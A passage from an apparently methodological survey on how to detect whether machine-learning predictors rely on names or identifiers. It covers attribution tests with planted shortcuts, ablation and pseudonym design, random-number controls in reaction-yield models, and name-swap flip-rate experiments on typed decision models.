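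Bastings and colleagues then took as many top-ranked words as the shortcut contained and measured precision, the share of those words that belonged to the shortcut. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across three datasets and three types of shortcut for an LSTM (an older type of language network) and for BERT (a transformer).

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
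| Gradient times input | 0.35 to 1.00 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 to 1.00 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
| LIME | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 1.00 |

No method was best for both networks. The simplest, the size of the gradient, worked very well for BERT but often missed one of the two words for the LSTM. The results for integrated gradients also depended on the baseline. The table shows them with an "unknown" or "mask" token, but with a padding token the method's precision for BERT ranged from 0.14 to 0.79. Each result comes from a single trained network, so small differences mean little, but the differences described here are large. An auditor who wants to rely on a method should first plant a shortcut in a copy of the training data and check whether the method finds it.

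Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, ran a similar test with real names. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the negative reviews' actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy on those reviews from 84% to 54%. Putting the positive reviews' actor into negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the opposite class's name.

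The researchers then compared the credit that each method gave to a planted name and to a random name in the same review. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. Their own method did about as well as LIME by one measure and better by another. It finds attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) whose output favours one label, then traces that output back to individual words. It needs one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME. When the researchers switched off the heads it found, contradicting names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, which confirms that those heads carried much of the shortcut. However, the comparison tests only whether a method can tell a planted name from a random one, and an auditor must also pick the planted name out from all the other words.

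### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder situation with images. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the mark if adding it to other images made the network choose that class more than 85% of the time. Networks that did so less than 10% of the time served as controls.

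The table shows how closely each method's credit map matched one that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Bone age: relies on tag | Bone age: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
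| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag almost as much when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. For dogs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the network ignored it. A credit map that highlights a name is therefore weak evidence that the predictor relies on the name. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

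Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on ordinary images without the tag, as an auditor unaware of the tag would. For bone age, three of the four methods gave different maps for the two kinds of network, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. This difference is little help in practice, because an auditor usually has no clean network to compare with the suspect one.

In one study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the classifier relied on a planted mark and participants had not been warned, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three types of explanation. When participants had been warned, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that tests whether a network uses a concept the auditor has specified. With SmoothGrad, it stayed at 3.

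Ribeiro and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result with a classifier they deliberately trained on 20 photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterward. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. But snow is easy to see and name, and the study had no control group that answered the questions twice without explanations.

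Anyone who sees a column called "patient_id" at the top of an attribution ranking will be suspicious. Hidden identifiers are harder to spot. In the KDD Cup, attribution might have given high credit to some of the 117 unexplained image features, but nobody could have told from this whether they revealed a tumour or the source of the record.

Newer methods try to describe what a predictor uses in terms people can recognise. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method described three of the four clearly, described the fourth, wind, only as "a continuous sound", and raised no false alarms. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%. As the networks relied more on the shortcut, the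 credit for real concepts in the images fell, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.85 on two datasets. Falling credit could warn an auditor of a shortcut without identifying it, but here too the evidence comes from comparing several networks.

### From a suspicious field to an intervention

Attribution is most useful for choosing which fields to test. An auditor can run it on new records of known entities, combine copies of the same identifier, and look for names or source tags near the top of the ranking. The auditor can then test those fields by changing them. The predictor may still rely on a low-ranked field, so the auditor should test known identifiers whatever their rank. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution this way to decide how to alter texts, and the failures it found included over-reliance on named entities.

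Methods other than attribution can also supply candidate cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose superficial cues in the training texts and kept those that correlated with a label. In a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, for example, the word "never" was associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. They then tested whether a classifier used each cue by removing it from texts while preserving the meaning, and measuring the change in the prediction. BERT relied on nine of ten cues, and RoBERTa, a similar network trained on the same examples, on only six. In a separate test on sentiment classification, the classifier relied on none of the cues that had correlated with a label.

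## Removing or scrambling names to measure what they contribute

To test whether a predictor relies on a name, an auditor can use ablation, which means removing the name, or scrambling it so that it no longer identifies anything, and measuring how much performance changes. This comparison alone is easy to misread, because the content may be able to replace the name. The auditor should therefore also measure how well the name alone predicts the outcome.

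### Four versions of the input

The basic design uses four versions of each record: the full input, the content only, the name only, and neither. The last version keeps only leftovers such as the date or the length of a text. If these predict the outcome better than always guessing the most common outcome, the records contain a cue that the auditor has missed.

The table gives invented accuracy scores on new records of known entities, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

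| Full input | Content only | Name only | Neither | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 55% | 50% | The name adds almost nothing |
| 90% | 60% | 88% | 50% | The name supplies most of the accuracy |
| 90% | 88% | 88% | 50% | Name and content are redundant |
| 90% | 65% | 50% | 50% | The name helps only together with the content |

When name and content are redundant, removing either one costs only 2 points. An auditor who removed only the name would conclude that it hardly matters, although the full predictor might be using nothing else. The name-only score reveals the problem. One way to measure the redundancy is:

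overlap = (name only − neither) + (content only − neither) − (full − neither)

For the redundant case this gives 38 + 38 − 40 = 36 points. A negative overlap means that name and content together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Suppose a predictor has to decide whether a patient's blood pressure is higher than usual for that patient. The name alone doesn't help and the reading alone helps only a little, but together they are almost enough to decide. Removing the name then lowers the score by 25 points, and the overlap is −25. Using the name here is not a shortcut, because the task requires comparing the reading with the patient's usual level, but the predictor still won't work for a patient it has no history for.

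Scores on unseen entities help interpret the redundant case. Suppose a model trained on the content alone gets 86% right on unseen entities. If the full predictor also gets about 86%, it has learned to use the content, but if it gets 60%, it was relying on the name. The name-only score on unseen entities indicates what kind of information the name supplies. It falls to 50% if the predictor only remembered outcomes, and stays higher if the name also reveals something general, such as an AI model's size.

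### Masking at test time or retraining

An auditor can get a content-only score by keeping the trained predictor and masking the name in the test records, or by removing the name from all the records and training a new predictor. Masking measures how much the trained predictor depends on the name, while retraining measures how much the name adds to what the same type of predictor can learn from everything else.

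Randomising fields at test time and retraining without them can give very different results. In the ET-BERT experiment, accuracy fell to 19.5% when the researchers randomised three fields in the test packets, but only to 52.2% when they retrained the network without those fields. The other fields could therefore support much better predictions than the original network made after the randomisation. The random values may also have pushed the network towards wrong answers, which would exaggerate the first drop.

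Masking can overstate reliance because the predictor may not have been trained on masked records. In the KDD Cup data, for example, software that stores a blank patient number as 0 would put every patient in the ID range where 36% had cancer, so the predictor would treat a missing ID as a real one. Masking can also understate reliance if a copy of the name remains elsewhere in the record.

Retraining with the names removed or scrambled avoids giving the predictor unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different predictor from the original. If the content contains a hidden identifier, the new predictor can learn to use it in place of the name. Accuracy may then hardly fall, even if the original relied entirely on the name. Two training runs can also differ by chance, as they did for the forecaster NCPL, so the auditor should repeat the training several times before interpreting a small difference.

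If masking the name lowers performance a lot but retraining without it lowers performance only a little, the predictor relies on the name but a replacement could do without it. Before adopting the replacement, the developer should check that it also works on unseen entities. If both lower performance a lot, the name probably supplies information that the content lacks, and the developer has to decide whether that information is legitimate.

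### Names and text in relation extraction

Relation extraction means working out from a text how two named things are related, for example that Elon Musk founded SpaceX. A model is supposed to find the relation in the wording, but it might also recognise the names. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2020) compared three versions of the input on four benchmarks. The text-only version replaced both names with a special token.

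| Benchmark | Text and names | Text only | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki80 (accuracy) | 0.861 | 0.734 | 0.763 |
| TACRED (F1) | 0.666 | 0.554 | 0.412 |
| NYT-10 (area under curve) | 0.349 | 0.216 | 0.185 |
| Wiki-Distant (area under curve) | 0.222 | 0.145 | 0.173 |

The curve in the last two rows plots precision against recall, so a score below 0.5 doesn't mean the model did worse than guessing. On two of the four benchmarks, the names alone were more useful than the text alone.

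An overlapping group of researchers then examined what the names supply. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names*, used TACRED, which also gives the type of each named thing, such as person or date. These are the F1 scores of the language model BERT:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Text and names | 0.683 |
| Text and types | 0.686 |
| Text only | 0.570 |
| Names only | 0.466 |
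| Types only | 0.277 |

Adding names to the text raised the score by 0.113, and adding only the types raised it by 0.116, so most of what the names contributed was type information. Type is a legitimate cue. A reader can tell from the name "JFK International Airport" that it is an airport and rule out relations that hold only between people. The cue also works for airports that never appeared in the training data.

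Without the text, names scored 0.466 and types only 0.277, so names contained information beyond types that could predict the relation. The value of this extra information is more doubtful, since some of it was probably memorised. In one test sentence, a woman "was born in Washington state", but BERT answered that she lived there. In the training data, "Washington" had appeared only with the relation for a person's state of residence. A CNN, an older type of network, did worse with text and names (0.547) than with text and types (0.591).

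Not all of the extra information is a shortcut, though. Replacing the names with types left BERT unable to link "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" as names for the same boy.

Peng and colleagues also read a sample of the sentences that BERT got right with names but wrong without them. In 31% of these, even a human could not have identified the relation without the names. For example, a sentence about the leader of a Baptist group does not reveal her religion once a placeholder replaces "Baptist". In another 27%, removing the names made the sentence ambiguous, for instance between a country and a state. Masking therefore removed information that the task requires in more than half of the sample. In the remaining 42%, the wording was clear but BERT still got the relation wrong. The researchers suspect that the full model gets such sentences right by relying on superficial cues in the names. That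 is plausible, but the entity types that the names reveal might also have been enough.

The amount of training data mattered too. When trained on 1% of the data, BERT scored 0.220 from the names alone, 0.167 from the text alone and 0.211 from both. When trained on all of it, BERT did clearly better from the text alone than from the names alone. An ablation on a small dataset may therefore exaggerate how much a predictor would rely on names if it had more data.

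The comparison also depends on the setup. On Wiki80, Peng and colleagues got 0.810 from text alone and 0.781 from names alone. Han and colleagues found the opposite order, although both groups used BERT. One possible reason is that Peng and colleagues used different placeholders for the two names.

Neither study scored seen and unseen names separately. In the closest test, BERT saw one example of each of five relations and had to match each new sentence to one of them, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers trained BERT for this task on Wikipedia text.

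| Test sentences | Text and names | Text only | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 91.1% | 86.6% | 70.1% |
| Biomedical | 74.6% | 68.3% | 31.6% |

On biomedical sentences, the model's advantage over guessing shrank from 50 to 12 points with names alone, and from 67 to 48 with text alone. The patterns it had learned in wording carried over to the new field much better than those it had learned in names.

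### Random numbers in place of chemistry

An auditor can also do the reverse and scramble the content while leaving each entity recognisable. The best-known example concerns a model from *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning* (Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues, 2018), a random forest trained to predict the yield of a reaction that joins a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom. The data covered 3,955 combinations of four ingredients, one of which was an additive that might spoil the reaction. The model received 120 calculated chemical properties of the ingredients and predicted yields much better than linear regression did.

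Chuang and Keiser (2018), in *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, replaced the molecules' chemical properties with random numbers. According to Chemistry World, a model trained on these "barcodes" predicted yields almost as well as the original. Random numbers contain no chemistry, but they distinguish one molecule from another. Each of the 22 additives appeared in about 180 reactions, so a random split puts every additive in the training data many times, and the model can learn the typical yield for each molecule from its barcode.

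The result is similar to the one for DeepPurpose, a network that predicts whether a molecule binds to a protein and that hardly got worse when researchers shuffled the structures. It means that a model could get this score without learning any chemistry, though the original model may still have learned some. As Keiser said in UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), "This doesn't mean that chemical features aren't involved". The study had failed to prove that they were.

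Zahrt, Henle and Denmark (2020), in *Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets*, found that whether chemical properties outperformed random numbers as model inputs depended on how the data were split. They combined 43 catalysts with 25 pairs of starting materials to give 1,075 reactions, and predicted how strongly each reaction favoured one of two mirror-image products. They trained models on 384 reactions and tested them on the other 691. With a random split, none of three sets of chemical properties did significantly better than random numbers. When they held out whole catalysts and starting materials, all three did. For reactions in which every ingredient was new, the predictions from random numbers were useless, while those from chemical properties were better. The properties therefore contained usable chemical information that the random split could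 not reveal.

The original authors, Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, replied with the same kind of test. *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”* (2018) reports that the model with chemical properties significantly outperformed the random ones on molecules outside the training data. Estrada also told Chemistry World that the test molecules should include some with extreme outcomes, because random models can't predict those. This is reasonable, since a model can predict the yield with an ordinary new additive by averaging over the known ones, but this fails for an additive that ruins the reaction.

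A later paper from the same laboratory, *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021), suggests that the advantage was real but small. The researchers held out each of the 22 additives in turn. Chemical properties improved the random forest's predictions by only 2% to 6% compared with random numbers, which they consider too little to make the model more useful for prediction. On a second dataset, of 740 reactions with 37 different alcohols, they held out each alcohol and found no significant difference between any of the models, including a simple average over known reactions under the same conditions.

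Żurański and colleagues then replaced the properties of one ingredient at a time with random numbers and retrained the model. Only the additive's properties mattered, as expected, because the test additives were the only ingredients missing from the training data. For the others, an identifier was enough. Replacing a single property of the additive had little effect, since correlated properties could compensate. The additive's most important properties described a particular carbon atom, which led the researchers to propose a mechanism by which some additives spoil the reaction, and their laboratory experiments supported it. Even a small improvement on held-out molecules can therefore reflect real chemistry, although the researchers acknowledge that they might have found the mechanism without the model.

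Chuang and Keiser recommend such controls more generally in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, which compares them to the control experiments of laboratory science. The random-number control is easy to run because it needs no new data, but it is most informative on a split with unseen entities, where the model can't use an entity's random numbers to recall what it learned about that entity in training.

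### Masking descriptions of AI models

Yu, You and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLinker*, tested how far predictors of AI benchmark results depend on names in the models' descriptions. They collected models and datasets from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and represented these as a graph. A link between a model and a dataset means that someone has reported the model's score on it. One task is to predict missing links, and another is to predict the scores. The predictors also receive a short text about each model and dataset. The researchers masked this text at four levels:

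- L0 removes benchmark scores.
- L1 also removes the names of datasets.
- L2 also removes information about the type of task.
- L3 also removes names that identify the model or dataset, and phrases such as claims to lead a ranking.

A language model that relied on text predicted links less accurately at L3 than at L1. Its average precision fell from 0.820 to 0.738, and its Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions and 0 for guessing, fell from 0.615 to 0.419. The text clearly contained useful cues, but names may not explain the whole drop. L3 also hides the type of task, which a predictor can legitimately use to judge whether a model suits that task.

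The performance of five graph neural networks, which also use the links between models and datasets, hardly changed. None lost more than 0.003 in average precision between L0 and L3, and their R² for predicting scores stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Yu and colleagues conclude that names and similar leaks do not drive these networks' results. This is convincing for names in the text, but the masking left the graph intact, and a model's links to particular datasets can identify it as well as its name does.

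Their test on unseen models supports this concern. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and GATv2, one of the graph networks, had an average error of 0.063 for models in its training graph and 0.094 for held-out models. GPT-5.2, a language model that used only the text, had errors of 0.137 and 0.138. The held-out models were therefore probably not much harder to predict, and GATv2 did worse on them because it had no earlier results for them. It was still more accurate than GPT-5.2, and than always predicting a dataset's average score, which had an error of 0.128, so it had also learned something that carried over to new models.

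### Random names in program code

Removing names can even improve predictions. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, asked three language models from 2024 whether pieces of Java code implemented a given algorithm, such as bubble sort or binary search. The models rated each piece from 0 to 4, and ratings above a threshold counted as a yes. The researchers then gave the variables and other named parts random names and repeated the test without retraining. Recall is the share of real implementations that a model found, and precision is the share of its yes answers that were right.

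| Model | Recall, original names | Recall, random names | Precision, original names | Precision, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 88% | 60% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 84% | 67% | 79% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 90% | 85% | 59% | 76% |

According to the paper's text, recall fell by 4 to 5 points for all three models, but its table shows Llama's recall rising by 4. Precision rose by 5 to 17 points. Neumüller and colleagues suggest that the original names were sometimes misleading, as when a method called "sort" does not use bubble sort.

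Greater caution alone can't explain the models' improvement with random names, though a higher threshold would also raise precision and lower recall. The researchers had chosen each model's threshold to give the best F1 score with the original names, and they kept it for the random ones. F1 still rose by 3 to 10 points, so the models did better with random names than they could have at any threshold with the original names.

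The precision figures are lower bounds, because the dataset may contain implementations that nobody labelled. The dataset's creators used text patterns to find candidate code. If these patterns matched informative names, implementations with uninformative names would be rare among the labelled examples, and the original names would look more useful in this dataset than they are in other code.

### What to put in place of the name

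Every replacement removes some things and keeps others. Take the sentence "Acme bought Birch in May, and Acme closed Birch's office."

| Replacement | What it keeps | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Only the surrounding text | The sentence no longer makes sense, or the predictor treats the blank as a value |
| One placeholder for every name | The position of each name | The predictor cannot tell who bought whom |
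| New random string for every mention | The position of each name | The predictor cannot tell that both mentions of Acme mean the same company |
| Consistent pseudonym within one record | Which mentions belong together | The pseudonym may suggest a type, nationality or real company |
| Consistent pseudonym in the whole dataset | Which records belong together | A retrained predictor can memorise the pseudonym |

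A placeholder can also reveal more than the auditor intends. Peng and colleagues replaced each name with a single token, because using one token per word would have revealed the name's length. Placeholders that give a type keep a legitimate cue, so comparing results from typed and untyped placeholders shows how much the type contributes.

The most important choice when using pseudonyms is whether they change from record to record. If each patient has the same new random number in all their records, a predictor can still learn that patient's usual outcome, as the chemical model did from its barcodes. To remove identity while keeping the text readable, the auditor should draw new pseudonyms for every record and use each one consistently within it. The remaining details may still identify the entity, which is a particular problem for anonymised prompts to language models.

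When names are masked at test time, the auditor can estimate how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the replacement itself by trying several replacements. If a blank lowers accuracy by 20 points and a plausible invented name lowers it by 5, much of the larger drop probably comes from the blank. The auditor can also replace an irrelevant word or field in the same way, which should change nothing if the predictor tolerates such edits. Using the real name of another known entity supplies wrong information instead of removing information. In the variance example, shuffled names lowered R² to −0.42, while a predictor that never received names scored 0.20.

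## Swapping names so that they contradict the content

Wrong names spoil an ablation, but they help show which cue a predictor follows. A predictor that uses only names can be as accurate as one that uses only content, as long as the name and the content point to the same answer. When an auditor swaps the names so that they point to a different answer, the two predictors disagree.

Suppose a model sends customers' messages to one of two departments, and each option has a name and a definition:

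- billing: invoices, payments and refunds
- technical: errors, crashes and slow pages

For the message "You charged me twice", the name and the definition both favour the first option. The auditor then swaps the names, so that "technical" labels the definition about invoices and "billing" labels the one about errors. A model that follows definitions now returns "technical", while a model that follows names still returns "billing". If both models were right on 90% of messages before the swap, the first is still right on 90%, but the second is right on only 10%.

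The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the chosen content changes when only the names are reassigned:

flip rate = cases in which the chosen content changes / all cases

In this example the content is the definition. The auditor has to compare the definitions the model chose, not the names it returned, because a model that follows names returns the same name both times and would look stable. The auditor can compute the flip rate without knowing the correct answers. With more than two options, however, the model may have switched to an unrelated option, so the auditor should also count how often the model chose the option that now has the right name.

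### An early test with replaced names

*How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this test, called ENTRE. It replaces the names of people and organisations in TACRED, a relation extraction benchmark, with random names of the same type, mostly from Wikipedia. The rest of each sentence stays the same, so the correct answer usually doesn't change.

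The F1 score of LUKE, a language model that did well on the original benchmark, fell from 0.727 to 0.450. In one sentence, LUKE had correctly identified a parent-child relation from "Kercher's mother, Arline Kercher". After ENTRE replaced the names with two unrelated ones, LUKE predicted no relation even though the word "mother" was still there, so the shared surname had presumably helped.

The drop overstates how often a new name changes the answer. ENTRE replaces names only in sentences that the model still gets right, and repeats this up to 200 times. If each replacement had an independent 2% chance of causing an error, about 98% of sentences would fail within 200 attempts. The score of 0.450 therefore reflects repeated attempts to find names that break the model, and the score with a single random name would be higher. A swapped name also suggests a particular wrong answer, which a random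 name may not do.

### Typed decision models and the neutral-name control

Swaps are easy to run on models whose options already have both a name and a definition. A *typed decision model* receives a text, a question and a list of options written by the caller, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. A program might use one to route a support ticket or to decide whether a command is safe to run. The caller uses the definition to state the rule that the model should apply.

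TypeSafe AI released the first of these models, Jev, on 15 September 2026, and other developers published open imitations within days. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers from the following days. Of the 27 that evaluated a model, only one tested whether decisions depend on the options' names.

One of the open models, Laya, has 421 million parameters. Its input lists each option as "name: definition", with a marker token in front. The network processes the whole input at once and outputs one score for each option at that option's marker.

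Swapping names on such a model also changes the order of either the names or the definitions in the list. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) gave Laya 951 questions with their options in several different orders. The order alone changed Laya's answer at least once on 25.8% of the questions. The rate was 54% for the third of questions on which Laya was least confident and 8% for the third on which it was most confident.

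An auditor can allow for this by repeating the swap with names that mean nothing for the task, such as A and B. This is the *neutral-name control*. The definitions move in the same way, but the names no longer favour either answer. So:

effect of the names' meaning = flip rate with the usual names − flip rate with neutral names

If the usual names give a flip rate of 30% and neutral names give 25%, the meaning of the names accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

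### Exchanging "no" and "yes"

In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun and Xu (2026) tested the model Laya on 1,200 yes-or-no decisions, 300 from each of four tasks. The tasks were to decide whether an invoice matched its order, whether a record of an AI agent's actions needed human review, whether a security alert was genuine, and whether a customer should talk to a person.

Swapping the definitions of "no" and "yes" flipped 76.9% of the decisions. Swapping those of "0" and "1" flipped 6.5%, so the meaning of the names accounts for about 70 percentage points. Across tasks, the flip rate for "no" and "yes" ranged from 56.7% to 92.7%, while the rate for "0" and "1" never exceeded 11.3%.

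Laya's AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.232, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model still separated the cases but ranked them in the wrong order, so reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.77.

The flip rate can also overstate a change. With the names "negative" and "positive", 48.3% of Laya's decisions flipped, but the AUC fell only from 0.826 to 0.758. A decision flips whenever its probability crosses 50%, so if the swap moves many probabilities from 45% to 55%, all of those decisions flip even though their ranking is unchanged. An auditor with labelled cases should therefore report both the flip rate and the AUC.

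Sun and Xu also tested Jev and Open-Jev, an independent open model built on a different network. To check whether "0" and "1" were neutral, they added pairs of random five-character strings such as "xg6a6" and "e97ce". The table gives the flip rates.

| Names exchanged | Laya | Jev | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| no/yes | 80.5% | 32.5% | 19.5% |
| false/true | 60.9% | 31.9% | 47.8% |
| Neutral (average of 0/1 and A/B) | 7.9% | 1.9% | 14.8% |
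| Random strings (average) | 6.9% | 2.0% | 11.7% |

The columns for Laya and Open-Jev include 600 more decisions whose definitions begin with the word for the opposite answer. Including them probably makes the effect of the names look larger, and it is why Laya's rate for "no" and "yes" is higher here than the 76.9% above.

Swapping "no" and "yes" lowered Jev's AUC from 0.815 to 0.581, so Jev mostly lost the ability to rank the cases, while Laya ranked them backwards. Jev can give different answers to identical requests, but when the researchers sent the same requests twice, at most 1.3% of its decisions changed, too few to explain the drop.

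Before the swap, Laya's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the yes cases and on the no cases) was 86% with random strings and 87% with the other neutral names. The low flip rate is therefore not due to Laya having stopped distinguishing the options.

The results for Open-Jev are harder to interpret. Exchanging "A" and "B" flipped 26.0% of its decisions, more than exchanging "no" and "yes". Exchanging two random strings flipped between 2.0% and 31.6%, depending on the pair. The model's balanced accuracy was only about 60%, so many of its decisions may have been so close that any small change could flip them. With such a model, a single neutral pair could give almost any control value, so an auditor should average over several pairs.

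### Rules that appear only in the definitions

One objection to swapped requests is that a caller who puts the name "no" in front of the definition of yes has arguably made a mistake, and a model that trusts the name might be guessing what the caller meant. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) therefore also reports tests in which names and definitions never contradict each other.

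The first experiment removed either the names or the definitions. On 833 questions about the sentiment of film reviews and about whether one sentence follows from another, a version of Laya called laya-typed-decisions was right 84.9% of the time with both names and definitions and 85.6% without the definitions, which is no measurable difference. Yet the definitions contained most of the information. With letters as names, the model was right 79.7% of the time when it had the definitions, compared with 56.9% when it had neither meaningful names nor definitions.

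These questions can't show whether a model will apply a rule that only the definition states, because the model can answer them from names like "positive". Azizi and colleagues therefore built PolicyBench, a set of artificial support tickets. Each ticket comes with a rule, such as escalating it if the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for a refund. The options are called "escalate" and "hold", and only their definitions state the rule. A program generates each ticket from known attributes and computes the correct answer from them, which prevents labelling errors.

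laya-typed-decisions was right on 74.2% of 3,500 decisions with the names "escalate" and "hold", and on 89.3% with "A" and "B", a gain of 15.1 points even though the original names were correct. The researchers also sent the same requests with an empty ticket. With the meaningful names, the model's decision matched its decision on the empty ticket in 63.4% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the letters. The names seem to have reduced the ticket's influence on the model's decisions.

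The effect of misleading names on accuracy depended on the model. Swapping "escalate" and "hold" raised the accuracy of laya-typed-decisions to 83.6% but lowered that of the standard version of Laya from 79.1% to 53.0%. The swapped names may happen to push one model towards the right answer on some rules, so the researchers treat the comparison between the correct names and letters as their main result.

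The first version of PolicyBench defined the second option only as "none of the above applies", a flaw that anyone designing such a test could repeat. Swapping the letters changed the accuracy of laya-typed-decisions by 6.6 points, which looked like a bias toward one letter. Writing out both definitions in full reduced the difference to 0.2 points, so the model had apparently been biased toward whichever option had the more specific definition.

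### The input text or the decision head?

A fourth open model, VON, was equally accurate whatever the options were called, because its code writes only their definitions into the input and uses the names to report the answer. Laya's code writes "name: definition" instead. Azizi and colleagues changed the one expression that writes the options into the input in both programs, without retraining either model. The table gives the accuracy before and after the change.

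| Test | Model | Correct names | Letters | Another option's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyBench | Laya | 74.2% | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| PolicyBench | Laya, names removed from input | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| PolicyBench | VON | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| PolicyBench | VON, names added to input | 87.5% | 90.8% | 83.4% |
| Reviews and sentence pairs | Laya | 84.9% | 79.7% | 13.6% |
| Reviews and sentence pairs | Laya, names removed from input | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
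| Reviews and sentence pairs | VON | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Reviews and sentence pairs | VON, names added to input | 85.7% | 85.1% | 22.8% |

Laya's results had to be identical within each row without names, because the three requests are then the same input. It is more surprising that Laya still worked well with options in a form it does not normally receive. The change to VON is the stronger experiment, because nothing guaranteed that VON would follow names once it received them. Its accuracy fell to 22.8% when the names contradicted the definitions.

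Azizi and colleagues present this as evidence against an earlier explanation. They write that Sun and his co-authors attributed the effect to the "constrained decision head", the part of the model that turns the network's output into probabilities for the listed options. To test that idea, they used ordinary language models, which have no such head, as classifiers by calculating the probability each model assigned to the text of each option. On PolicyBench, replacing the names with letters still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 12.0 points and that of Mistral-7B by 15.3 points. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 12.4 points, but with letters it gave the same answer to 98.6% of the tickets, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of names.

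This is convincing evidence that the effect doesn't require a decision head, but Sun and Xu do not claim that it does. The title that Azizi and colleagues cite contains the words "a constrained decision head follows the option name", which is easy to read as that claim. In the paper, Sun and Xu cite earlier findings that ordinary language models also stick to the usual meanings of labels, and describe their result as the same behaviour in another kind of model. They use the head only to explain why the effect differs in size between Laya and Open-Jev. Laya scores a single marker for each option, whereas Open-Jev averages over every token of the name and the definition. They argue that this averaging gives a one-word name little weight next to a long definition.

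The evidence for this narrower explanation is weak. Laya and Open-Jev also differ in their underlying networks, and Tang and Zheng point out that the researchers did not isolate the effect of averaging. Averaging doesn't explain why "A" and "B", which are as short as names can be, flipped more of Open-Jev's decisions than "no" and "yes". Azizi and colleagues did not test Open-Jev, so their results don't settle the question. A proper test would train the same network on the same data with each scoring method.

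The two explanations are compatible. A name can influence the decision only if it reaches the network, and how the model scores options may affect the strength of that influence. Neither explains why a network that receives both a name and a definition gives the name so much weight.

### Where the network reads the name

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) examines Laya's internals to find out how an option's name influences its decision. In 951 questions, the researchers moved each option's name to the next option's definition. The released version of Laya then chose the option with the right name 52.7% of the time and the option with the right definition 29.8% of the time. A version the researchers had fine-tuned on similar questions chose the option with the right name 58.8% of the time.

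Laya's network has 28 layers, each with 16 attention heads. The researchers blocked particular connections between tokens, such as those from each option's marker to that option's name, and measured what changed. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned version on a sample of 320 questions, with connections blocked only in layers 14 to 17.

| Blocked connection | Name followed after the swap | Accuracy with original names |
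|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its own name | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its own definition | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the customer's text | 67.5% | 90.3% |
| Marker to other options | 66.9% | 90.3% |

The marker uses both the name and the definition in these layers, and the name usually determines the answer when the two conflict. With the original names, blocking the marker's connection to either one hardly changes accuracy, because the other is enough to find the right option.

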